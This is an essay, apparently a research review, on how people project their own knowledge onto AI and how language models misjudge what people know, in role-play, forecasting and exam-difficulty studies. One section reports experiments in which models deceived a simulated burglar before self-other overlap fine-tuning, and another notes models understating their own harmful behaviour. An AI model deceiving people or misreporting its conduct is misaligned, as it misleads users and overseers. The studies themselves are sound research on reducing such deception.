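Most people form their opinion of a chatbot from a handful of answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making this kind of judgment. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 standard tests of AI, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

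For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, they usually went by which subjects they thought were related. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to lower their confidence about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy did not affect their confidence about arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux think this fits their own account, with a separate scale of ability for each group of related subjects.

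A model's abilities may not go together the way a person's do. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly answered a question about income and saving but got a sum with negative numbers wrong. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right. Vafa and colleagues point out that such misplaced confidence can make a better model worse in practice. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model do advanced calculus will trust it with basic calculus too, and so will get more wrong answers from it than from the first.

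To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models and scored each model from 0 to 1 for how well the two matched. When misplaced trust and misplaced doubt were equally bad, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When errors were so serious that people should use a model only if they were 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest, 0.392. This reversal is suggestive at best, because the margin is small and Vafa and colleagues estimated the expectations with BERT, a language model they had trained on the survey.

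People also seem slow to give up the idea that an AI is good or bad at everything. In an experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's strength or weakness in one area to extend to others, even after seeing evidence against this. They also overestimated how well the AI would do compared with themselves.

All of these systems are now old. Dreyfuss and Raux's maths results are for ChatGPT 3.5 alone, and the newest models in the other two experiments with named systems were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Current models would solve nearly all of the 414 maths problems, so anyone who still expects them to struggle with the hard ones is underestimating them. But people may not predict AI any better now. In He and colleagues' experiment, predictions fitted the two smaller models better than the two larger ones, so greater ability did not bring a model's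 choices closer to what people expected. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite research from 2024 in which AI agents had trouble with tasks that people find simple. The projection weight depends on the people making the predictions, so it is more likely than the size of the error to carry over to new models.

### Playing against language models

A player's expectations of an AI opponent affect how she plays. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, used a version of the guessing game in He and colleagues' experiment. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Random choices would average 50 and make the target 33. Players who expect this will choose about 33, which lowers the target to 22, and players who expect that will go lower still. If everyone follows this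 reasoning to its end, they all choose zero. A very low number makes sense only against opponents likely to think several steps ahead.

In a game where each player chose a number, 72 students chose an average of 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share who chose zero was 4% against students and 15% against the models. Both models chose 50. The students had overestimated the models' foresight, but this didn't hurt their chances of winning, because any number below 50 would beat two opponents who both chose 50.

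Eleven students chose zero against the models. Six said that the models would reason their way to zero. Four said that the models would cooperate, so that everybody would choose zero and share the prize. The claim in the paper's title that people expect cooperation is therefore based on what four students said. In He and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, people expected the chatbot to cooperate slightly less often than they themselves cooperated.

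The evidence that people expect rationality is also fairly weak. Everyone played against humans first, and some may have chosen lower numbers later just because they had had more time to think. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the human version of this game came before all the others, the difference between the averages fell from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. In a study by He and colleagues that used a similar game, participants expected almost the same guess from a chatbot as from people. These participants were a broader group than Barak and Costa-Gomes's students, most of whom studied quantitative subjects. Among those students, the ones who reasoned best in a two-player version were more inclined to choose zero against the models, though this difference narrowly missed significance. If the difference is real, people who think several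 steps ahead may be projecting their own reasoning onto the machine.

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Yet* that players hardly adjusted to AI opponents in a more complicated game. In their version of *Colonel Blotto*, two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. No plan is best against every opponent, so a good player has to consider what opponents are likely to do.

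Just over 200 people entered each of three tournaments in the autumn of 2025, and they could submit a different plan each time. They competed only with one another in the first, with a few AI entries as well in the second, and with an equal number of AI entries in the third. In each tournament, about half the people chose the same type of plan, which concentrated on five states and made only token visits to the rest (55%, 50% and 48%). The AI entries came from 26 models, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 did best. Many of the AI plans were quite different from the human ones. In the third tournament, 27% spread the trips almost evenly, compared with 7% of the human plans.

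Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people treated the models much like human competitors. That is possible, but people may also have kept the same plan because inventing another was not worth the trouble. All the plans had the same deadline, so nobody could learn from the first tournament before entering the next, and the main prize was a signed popular science book. Keeping one plan also did people little harm, since humans took all of the top ten places in every tournament.

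### Projecting less onto machines

Some evidence suggests that people project less onto machines than onto one another. In 2022 Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner found that people believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, and that this belief is partly an illusion. People worry that algorithms are "black boxes", but human decision-makers are hard to see into as well. When people wonder how a judge reaches a decision, they imagine how they would reach it and assume that the judge does the same. They are less willing to assume this about an algorithm, so they notice that they don't know how it works.

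Bonezzi and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the similar projection weights that He and colleagues found for a chatbot and for people. But Bonezzi and colleagues studied how people think a decision is made, while He and colleagues studied what people think the decision will be. Someone can admit that she has no idea how a chatbot works and still guess that it would give away about as much as she would, because she has no better basis for a guess. The kind of machine may also matter, since a formula that scores loan applications reminds people less of a human mind than a chatbot does.

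The two findings also conflict less than they first appear to. In six of He and colleagues' nine decisions, the weight was lower for the chatbot than for people. For three of the four gifts, it was 63% to 75% as large. This reduction fits Ames's finding that people project less onto targets that seem unlike them, but it is surprisingly small given how little the participants had in common with GPT-4o.

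### The opposite errors

People who take humans as the model can also wrongly deny that a machine has an ability. This error is the counterpart of anthropodenial in the study of animals. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Rathkopf and Millière, 2026) describes two ways this happens with language models.

The first, *auxiliary oversight*, is to overlook something incidental that stops a model from showing what it can do. Early versions of ChatGPT were notorious for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". A child who made this mistake would probably be unable to spell or to count. But language models receive text in chunks, often several letters long, rather than as individual letters. The mistake was real, but it was poor evidence about whether the model could count. In the guessing game, He and colleagues required GPT-4o to answer immediately, which may have had a similar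 effect because a good choice takes several steps of reasoning.

The second, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is deciding that a model lacks real competence because it gets its answers differently from people. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It converted the numbers into sines and cosines and combined them using trigonometric identities. People don't add this way, but the method gives the right answer for pairs of numbers that weren't in the network's training data. Someone who says the network can't really add is treating the human method as part of the definition of addition.

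A strange method can also be a warning. If a model recognises dogs by the grass in the background, there is good reason to expect it to fail indoors. A method should be judged by whether it will keep working on new cases, and its resemblance to human methods is at most a rough guide to that. Rathkopf recommends alternating between testing what a model does and studying the mechanism inside it. This would also help with the opposite error of crediting a model with a human ability because its answers sound human.

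Valerio Capraro has hypothesised that people may also begin to reason in the other direction and take language models as their model of humans, which he calls "LLMorphism". Someone who knows that a chatbot produces fluent answers by predicting words might conclude that her colleagues do nothing more than that when they talk. This inference would have the same flaw as applying Mill's argument from analogy to machines, because similar behaviour can have different causes. Researchers could test the hypothesis by teaching some people how language models work and seeing whether they then think that other people understand less of their own words.

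## AI systems that model others through themselves

An AI that works with people has to predict them. A tutoring program must estimate what a pupil already knows, and a travel assistant must work out what kind of holiday its user would enjoy. If such a system uses itself as a model of them, it could misjudge people much as people misjudge AI.

1. The AI predicts a person by running its own processes on her situation, which is simulation.
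2. Its knowledge, abilities and aims differ from hers.
3. It corrects for these differences by too little.
4. Its errors about her are therefore in the direction of what it would know, do or want itself.

The conclusion follows if the rest of the AI's evidence is unbiased, but all three premises are open to objection.

The most doubtful premise is that the AI runs its own processes to model others. To continue human text, a language model has to predict both a flat-earther's next sentence and an astronomer's, and it can do this without having its own view of the earth's shape. In Humphrey's account, animals needed an inner eye because they had only one lifetime of data, but a language model has data from a great many lifetimes.

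Language models also seem to have little information about themselves in particular. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve model versions behaved in nine sets of tests, such as how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, and asked each model to predict its own rates. Even when a model was given the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its behaviour. When the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation between their predictions and their own behaviour was 0.28. The models seem to have predicted their own behaviour from a general picture of AI systems, which is nearly the reverse of projection.

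This result makes it less likely that language models predict people by using a *self-model*, a representation of their own tendencies. But simulation doesn't require one. A chess player can put herself in her opponent's position without being able to describe her own style. The network that predicts people also produces the system's own answers, and developers train it to give correct and helpful ones. That training could shift its predictions about people as a side effect, much as a person's own knowledge may distort her judgments about another mind.

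How far an AI differs from people depends on the question. It often knows facts that its user does not, and the correct projection weight for those facts is 0. On matters of taste or behaviour, a system trained on human writing may answer much as the average person would, so projection would do little harm. But its answers can also differ, as when GPT-4o was much more generous to strangers than people were.

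The premise about correction comes from the anchoring model of human judgment, in which people adjust away from their own view and stop at the first plausible answer. A machine has no obvious reason to stop there. Training that compares its predictions with what people did should move its projection weight toward the best value. But this only works for questions with enough data, and a system could also correct too far, like the child who assumed that an ignorant adult would name the wrong colour.

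### Self Other-Modeling

Some researchers have built simulation into a system deliberately. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed programs, or *agents*, for two-player games in which neither player can see the other's goal. Each agent has a neural network that gives the probability of every possible move, and the agent improves it through trial and error. In their method, Self Other-Modeling, the agent also uses this network to work out what the other player wants:

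1. The agent begins by treating all the other player's possible goals as equally likely.
2. It watches the other player make a move.
3. It runs its own network from the other player's position, with the guessed goal in place of its own, to see what move it would have made.
4. It compares this prediction with the actual move and adjusts the guessed goal to make the actual move more probable. The network itself stays the same. The agent usually repeats this adjustment ten times.
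5. It chooses its own next move using the goal that now seems most likely.

Suppose the other player walks past a red coin to reach a blue one. An agent collecting red coins would have stopped for the red one, so the other player is more likely to be collecting blue coins.

The design also builds in a small curse-of-knowledge error. To predict the other player's move, the network needs that player's belief about the agent's goal as an input. The agent enters its real goal instead, although the other player cannot see it.

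Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three games. In one, two partners each had a secret colour. Both were rewarded when either collected coins of one of their two colours and penalised when either collected coins of a third colour. Agents using the method collected significantly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents of three other designs collected about as many of each, even though two of these designs were trained to predict the partner's next move. In a competitive game, agents using the method won about 75–80% of the time against the other designs, but lost by a large margin to an agent that had been told its opponent's goal. Across the three games, agents using the method identified the other player's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

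These results show that simulation can work well when the other player is similar to the agent. Both players had the same moves and rules and had learned the same game. The remaining game was a harder test. One player had to hold a door open while the other went through it, so an agent could use itself as a model only after learning both roles. Its advantage over the other designs was smaller in this game. Raileanu and colleagues left players unlike the agent to future work.

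The method has a weakness with such players because the agent can adjust only the goal it attributes to them. Suppose a player wants blue coins but plans badly and keeps wandering toward red ones. The agent cannot attribute this to poor planning, so it will tend to infer that she wants red coins.

### Inferring what a person wants

The same problem arises in *reward inference*, in which an AI works out a person's preferences from her behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes make mistakes. For a choice between two options, the standard model is:

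odds of choosing the better option = exp(β × *d*)

Here *d* is how much more the person values the better option, and β measures how consistently she chooses it. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose a woman picks the better of two options 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5, so β × *d* is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If her true β is 1, the difference in value, *d*, is 0.41. An AI that has a β of 10 and assumes she does too will infer a difference of only 0.04. With a real difference of 0.41, the AI would choose the better option 98% of the time, so it reads her 60% as near indifference. If the better option has an added drawback of 0.1 on the same scale, the AI will wrongly decide that the drawback outweighs the benefit.

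The AI has projected its own consistency onto her with a weight of 1. This leads it to judge her as closer to indifferent than she is, whatever the AI itself would prefer. Projecting an ability can therefore cause a mistake about preferences that doesn't look like projection, because the mistake doesn't lean toward the AI's own values.

The AI in this example still knows which option she prefers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain that under this model a wrong β changes the scale of the inferred preferences but not their order. That result assumes the AI knows how often she makes each choice. If it has seen only one choice, a wrong β can mislead it about the order too. Suppose the AI knows that one option is better by 0.41 but has no idea which, and she picks the worse one. With a β of 1, the AI should be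 60% confident that she picked the better one, but with a β of 10 it will be 98% confident.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same danger in simulations. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because it made the AI draw overconfident conclusions from people's mistakes. They also asked seven people to guide a character through a grid using slippery controls. The AI inferred people's goals from these demonstrations better when it estimated β from their performance on other tasks than when it used a default of 1. The sample was very small, but it is sensible to measure how reliably people choose instead of assuming it.

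Other differences between an AI and a person can cause larger errors. Skalse and Abate prove that if the AI is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts delayed rewards, or about what her actions lead to, the preferences it infers may be nearly unrelated to her real ones. For example, a driver who doesn't know that a road is closed may head for the barrier. An AI that projects its own knowledge of the closure onto her could infer that she wants to reach the barrier.

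These proofs concern the worst case, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too constructed cases in which a tiny error about behaviour leads to a huge error about values, but only by making the person behave oddly in exactly the choices the AI had observed. Under a further assumption about how smoothly behaviour changes with values, they proved that the average error about values is at most proportional to the error about behaviour. Their experiments, some with human players, were consistent with this. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues left it unclear when the assumption holds. The two sets of results are compatible, since proving that large errors are possible doesn't show that they are common.

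Large errors also occur outside contrived cases. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. A shortsighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't foresee reaching a larger one. An AI that assumes she makes only random mistakes will conclude that she values the two rewards almost equally. With a β of 10, this assumption could be worse than ignoring her behaviour. The AI often did much better when it knew what kind of bias she had, even if it misjudged how strong the bias was.

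An AI can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys a different one in a flashy package. A robot that assumes she could compare them will wrongly conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, a robot that makes this kind of mistake infers the opposite of what the person wants.

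None of these studies shows that AI systems project. In most of them, the researchers chose what the AI would assume about people, often that they are nearly rational, and did not base that assumption on the AI's own choices. The resulting errors come from a false assumption about people and would look like projection only if the AI happened to be rational too.

### Self-other overlap

Self Other-Modeling uses similarity to predict others. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried instead to make a system more honest by training it to represent itself and others more alike. They took the idea from research on empathy, in which unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. Their method, self-other overlap fine-tuning, has four steps:

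1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model intends to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob.
2. They run the model on both prompts and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, at one layer of the network.
3. They calculate the average squared difference between the two sets of activations.
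4. They adjust the model to shrink this difference, and repeat the process with other pairs.

To test the method, Carauleanu and colleagues told each model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob. Both wanted to steal the same valuable object, and only the model knew which room the object was in. Bob then asked where the object was, and naming the wrong room counted as deception. They also tried a treasure hunt story and a "Perspectives" story in which the model had to say where Bob believed an object was. The table gives average results from five rounds of fine-tuning per model.

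| Model | Deceived the burglar, before | Deceived the burglar, after | Deceived a rival treasure hunter, after | Right about Bob's belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 95.2% |

Before training, all three models deceived the rival treasure hunter almost every time, so the method carried over to that story in the two larger models but not in Mistral. Telling the models to be honest made almost no difference. After training, the larger models' scores on a test of general ability fell slightly, from 8.8 to 8.4 and from 9.0 to 8.5.

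One critic found the main result unsurprising. A model asked which room it would suggest to itself names the room with the valuable object, so if training makes it treat Bob's question the same way, it will name that room to Bob. Vaiana replied that the training is symmetric, so it could just as well have made the model give the deceptive answer to both questions. This is a fair point about the direction of the change, but it doesn't show that the model became honest in any deeper sense. In one example after training, Mistral's answer gave Bob the correct room and described the plastic fork in the other room as a decoy to mislead people.

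The method could also make a model worse at understanding people who differ from it. To deceive Bob, a model has to represent that he lacks information it has. A good teacher also has to keep track of what she knows that her pupils don't. If training shrinks the model's representation of that difference, it may raise both the projection weight and the rate of honest answers.

The Perspectives results are reassuring only about a very easy case. In that story, the model finds an object in one room, while Bob finds the same kind of object in another and mentions having seen it there. The model can answer correctly by repeating what the story says about Bob, without estimating how much he knows or how his tastes differ from its own. All three models were right every time before training. Only CalmeRys got worse afterward, and it also had the largest drop in deception, though with three models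 that may be a coincidence.

Carauleanu and colleagues recognise that the method could remove useful distinctions between self and other. When they applied it to agents in a simple game, they added a training term that penalised changes in how the agent moved, and they suggest something similar for language models. Such a term protects only the abilities it measures, so to protect accuracy about people, it would have to include predictions about people who know less than the model or want different things.

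### A test for projection

Errors about people are good evidence of projection by an AI system if they meet three conditions:

1. They lean toward the system's own answer.
2. They differ between systems in the way those systems' own answers differ.
3. They move when someone changes the system's own answer.

To apply any of these, a researcher must know the system's own answer, and asking for it isn't enough. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated their own harmful behaviour compared with what they said about AI agents in general. This resembles self-enhancement in people, and it could hide projection or be mistaken for it. The researcher should therefore observe what the system does when it faces the choice itself.

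If an AI system's predictions about people err toward its own answers, that alone is weak evidence of projection. Suppose a system learned from economics textbooks that people are rational, and also learned to choose rationally itself. It will overestimate how closely people's choices match its own, even if it never uses its own choices to predict theirs.

Comparing systems helps separate these explanations. Suppose one system gives a stranger 50 of 100 tokens and predicts that people give 35, while another gives 90 and predicts 43. Their predictions differ by 8 tokens and their own gifts by 40, so if they have the same other evidence, the projection weight is 8/40, or 0.2. But systems from different companies may have learned from different texts, which could also explain why their predictions differ. The comparison also needs questions on which systems disagree. Blandfort and Pawar found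 that models largely agreed on which academic subjects were hard for them but differed much more in how they followed rules when carrying out tasks.

Changing a system's own answer gives the strongest evidence, for the same reason that handing out mugs at random did. A researcher could train one copy of a model to give more to strangers and another on unrelated material. If the first copy's gift rises from 50 to 80 and its prediction for people rises from 35 to 41, while the second copy's answers stay the same, the weight is again 0.2.

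But training can change more than the researcher intends. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at some narrow self-predictions, but their behaviour also changed, so a researcher would have to measure the system's own answer again after training. The examples of generous giving might also teach the model that *people* are generous. To check for this, the researcher could give a third copy the same examples, described as another program's behaviour. If that copy's own gifts stay the same but its prediction for people rises just as much, the examples taught it about people directly, and projection isn't needed to explain the rise.

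Researchers could use the same approach to test whether self-other overlap fine-tuning increases projection as it reduces deception. They would measure a model's projection weight before and after the training, on questions where people differ from the model.

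## What language models get wrong about what people know

A language model that writes a character's lines can give the character information that the model has but the character doesn't. For example, two mechanics in a video game are talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who speaks no Spanish. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character mentions the mirror and the warehouse, because the model can read Spanish. Yet most models correctly answer no when asked whether such a character understood the speech.

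Zhang (2026) opens *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* with this example. The problem can arise whenever a model speaks as someone who knows less than it does. For example, trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils, market researchers question simulated customers, and developers test chatbots with *user simulators*, language models instructed or trained to act as human users.

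### GPT-5 and the displaced violin

The better models now easily identify what someone believes, at least in familiar stories. In a paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave Birch and Bloom's violin story to three OpenAI models and collected 1,350 answers. GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge. Whether or not the story revealed the violin's new location, it put the chance that the girl would look first in the blue container, where she had left her violin, at almost exactly 100%.

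The older models did worse, but for other reasons. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12% to 35% and spread the rest over the others, as if it had been asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the story did not reveal the violin's location and about 77% when it did, the opposite of the effect a curse of knowledge would have.

GPT-5 may be better at working out beliefs, or the test may have been in its training data. Yongsatianchot changed the names, objects and colours without affecting the answers, but the plot still came from a well-known experiment. 100% may also not be the right answer. Even the students who did not know where the violin was gave some chance that the girl would look in the red container, and Birch and Bloom's experiment did not measure where people in her position look.

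Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how an average participant would answer. GPT-5 guessed that people would give the blue container 80% to 85%, but the students had given it roughly 60% to 70%. This error is in the direction of GPT-5's own answer, as it would be if GPT-5 were projecting. The models' predictions also differed from each other in the same direction as their own answers. GPT-4o guessed too low, and GPT-4o-mini again based its answer on where the violin was. But a model that misunderstands the story will get both questions wrong without projecting.

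GPT-5 also had another source for its figure. About half of its written reasoning mentioned research findings, such as studies in which 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Those studies typically used two containers, but this experiment used four. Applying their results here anyway would produce almost exactly GPT-5's prediction, so its own answer isn't needed to explain the figure.

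### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

Zhang's experiments test whether a model acts on what it can state about a character's knowledge. The model received a description of the character, a record of what people nearby had said, and either a list of the character's languages or a mark showing that the speech was inaudible. Each of the 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and its location. Zhang subtracted the percentage of replies that used the twin's hidden fact from the percentage that used the scene's own. Guesses cancel out, so a score of 0 means the hidden fact had no influence.

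Eleven open-weight models averaged 67 points when the character didn't know the language and 72 when the character couldn't hear the speech. Even when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, the models averaged 53 points.

These models mostly understood the scenes. Ten of the 11 correctly judged, in at least 87% of scenes, whether the character understood the foreign speech, and the leak was just as large in the scenes they got right (68 points). In one reply, the character denies understanding the speech and then reveals its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Two models often misread the mark for inaudible speech, so some of their errors came from that rather than from projection.

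The hidden facts also affected what characters did. Zhang tested four models on a character's choice between two places to search. Moving the hidden object to one of the places made characters 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to look there.

The twins provide the strongest kind of evidence in the test for projection, because they change what the model knows and leave the character the same. The replies changed with the model's knowledge, but most of these models did not conclude that the character understood Spanish, so they were not projecting their own understanding onto the character. They resemble the people in the director task who reached for objects they knew the director could not see.

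Zhang tested whether playing the character caused the leak by asking the models to write the same line in the role of the scene's author. They scored 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 when they played the character. The leak therefore depends very little on playing the character. Zhang suggests that it comes from fiction, where narrators often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters missed. A model trained on novels may continue a scene as an all-knowing narrator would. This is plausible, but testing it would require varying the fiction in a model's training data.

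Five of the six proprietary models, which companies offer only through their own services, avoided the error, scoring 9 points or less in the main conditions. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26 points for foreign speech, but its score fell to 3 when it reasoned at greater length. When the character was entitled to the information, all six models used it in about 99% of replies, so they were not withholding it in every case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, scored 71 and 78.

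Some of this good behaviour depended on details that should not matter. Gemma-4-31B scored 0 for unheard speech with one layout of the scene record and 62 with another. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 9 to 68 when Zhang changed only the description of the character. Changing four such features together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from almost 0 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A test that uses a single format can therefore miss the problem.

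### Pretending not to know

Researchers sometimes test a model's forecasting on past events by telling it to ignore everything after a certain date. Fischhoff similarly asked his students to answer as if they had not known the outcome. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow such an instruction. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. The models did much better on questions whose outcomes had probably appeared in their training data than on questions about later events. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap.

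The later questions might have been harder, so Zehan Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of that period, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25. On questions about events neither model could have known about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23).

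This is fairly good evidence that the models' knowledge influenced their answers, because the difference between the models matches the difference in what they knew. That knowledge made the forecasts more accurate than a faithful imitation of somebody in 2022 would have been. The models' written reasoning showed little sign of this influence, and more than 98% of it made no reference to events after the cutoff. Models trained specifically for reasoning showed larger gaps than the rest.

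A model's knowledge can influence its answers even to questions that have no correct answer. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 play survey respondents. Each respondent rated obscure but real items, such as psyllium husk, and invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". When the instructions said that a respondent had never heard of a real item, the two models the researchers asked about this never claimed to know it. Yet across five models, the respondents rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale, and household chemicals with a bad record 0.57 points lower than theirs.

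The pattern fits the model's own knowledge leaking into the simulated ratings, but the invented names are a weaker control than Zhang's twin scenes. A shopper who has never heard of either product might also prefer psyllium husk, since "Psyllyer humb" sounds made up. Sangmin Lee and colleagues note that measuring how far the simulated ratings are from real ones would require human respondents.

### Exam questions that students find hard

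A teacher who knows a subject well may underestimate how hard an exam will be. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for the same mistake. The researchers had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from four exams, then correlated each model's ranking of the questions with their difficulty for real students.

| Exam | Questions | Average correlation, all models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved |
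|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 26% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 32% |

GPT-5 did better on the exams than GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 more accurately judged how hard students found the questions on three of the four. The more advanced models tended to rate questions as too easy and to use only a narrow part of the difficulty scale. As models became more capable, their ratings grew more alike, and the models agreed with one another more than with the students' results.

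Ming Li and colleagues call this a curse of knowledge, and the models, which find the questions easy, do tend to rate them as easy for students. But a model that judged students by its own abilities should also rate the questions it gets wrong as harder than the ones it gets right, and most models' ratings had little to do with their own mistakes. In random pairs of one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the model rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time on average, when chance would give 50%. GPT-5 reached 67%.

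The growing agreement between models also suggests a cause other than projection. If each model used its own weaknesses to predict what students find hard, models with different weaknesses should make different errors. Similar training texts could instead have led them to the same mistakes about what students find hard.

However, a right or wrong answer is a crude measure of how hard a model finds a question. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) also recorded the probability models gave to the correct answer. For the best models, this probability had correlations of 0.33 and 0.39 with difficulty for real candidates on two medical exams, while whether the model answered correctly had a correlation of 0.27 on both. A model's uncertainty therefore gives some information about how hard students find a question that its right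 and wrong answers do not. The models in the 2025 study could have projected that uncertainty onto students without the comparison with their mistakes revealing it.

The 2025 study also showed the models the correct answers before asking for ratings. People who have seen the solution to a puzzle underestimate how long others will need to solve it, and models may make the same mistake. Comparing these ratings with ratings made without the answers would test directly for the curse of knowledge.

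Newer models do only slightly better on this task. Xiong and colleagues report correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 for Claude Opus 5 on the two medical exams. They also found that asking a model which of two questions is harder usually works better than asking it to rate each one on a scale.

### Simulated pupils

Ming Li and colleagues also told the models to answer the questions as a weak student would. This usually changed their scores by less than one percentage point. GPT-5, for example, got 94.6% of the medical questions right as itself and 93.9% as a weak student.

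In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had more success with simulated classes. They had ten open-weight models answer 631 maths questions from the main national assessment of American schoolchildren as 300 pupils at four levels of ability. The share of simulated pupils who solved each question, averaged over the ten models, had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with the real results, depending on the grade. Combining three of the best models raised the correlation to between 0.75 and 0.82. It was close to zero when the researchers asked the models directly what percentage of pupils would solve each question.

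Acquaye and colleagues gave the models official descriptions of what pupils at each level can do, while Ming Li and colleagues deliberately said little about what makes a student weak. The studies also measured success differently. A correlation is higher when the questions are in the right order, so a simulated class could be much too good at maths and still produce a high correlation.

Models that were worse at maths often simulated pupils better, as we would expect if a model's own knowledge affects how it plays a pupil. Gemma-2-9B solved 72% of the questions, and its correlations were 0.61 to 0.74. Qwen2.5-32B solved 93%, and its correlations were 0.51 to 0.62. But Llama-3-8B solved 81% and did worse than either, so maths ability doesn't fully explain the differences. The simulations were also better at showing which questions are hard than why. The most popular wrong answer in the simulated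 class matched the real one on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 20% to 25% by chance.

Staying in character seems to be harder in a conversation. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils with fixed misconceptions, all chosen because the pupil had broken character at least once. In a subtraction lesson, 67% of the lapses involved knowledge or methods the pupil was not supposed to have, compared with 55% in a science lesson and 37% in an addition lesson.

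Xu and colleagues then tested models on the situations in which a simulated pupil had known too much. GPT-5.3-chat broke character again in 62% of the subtraction cases when given only the teacher's last question, and in 70% to 90% when also given the earlier conversation. Some of this difference comes from the choice of cases, because GPT-5.3-chat had already failed in those same conversations, but most of the other models showed a similar pattern.

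More capable models generally broke character less often, though they presumably could subtract at least as well as less capable ones. Staying in character therefore seems to be a separate skill, and knowing more need not make a model worse at it. Because all the models could probably subtract, comparing them cannot show whether the errors vary with what a model knows.

Assistant training may also cause these errors without any projection. Developers train assistants to give correct and helpful answers, and a model may keep doing so whatever role it is playing. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants with the *base models* they were made from, which had learned only to continue text. The base models predicted what human speakers would say next more accurately and with more natural variety. This makes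 assistant training a plausible cause, but the study measured how closely the models' language matched people's, not whether simulated speakers knew too much.

### Keeping the knowledge out

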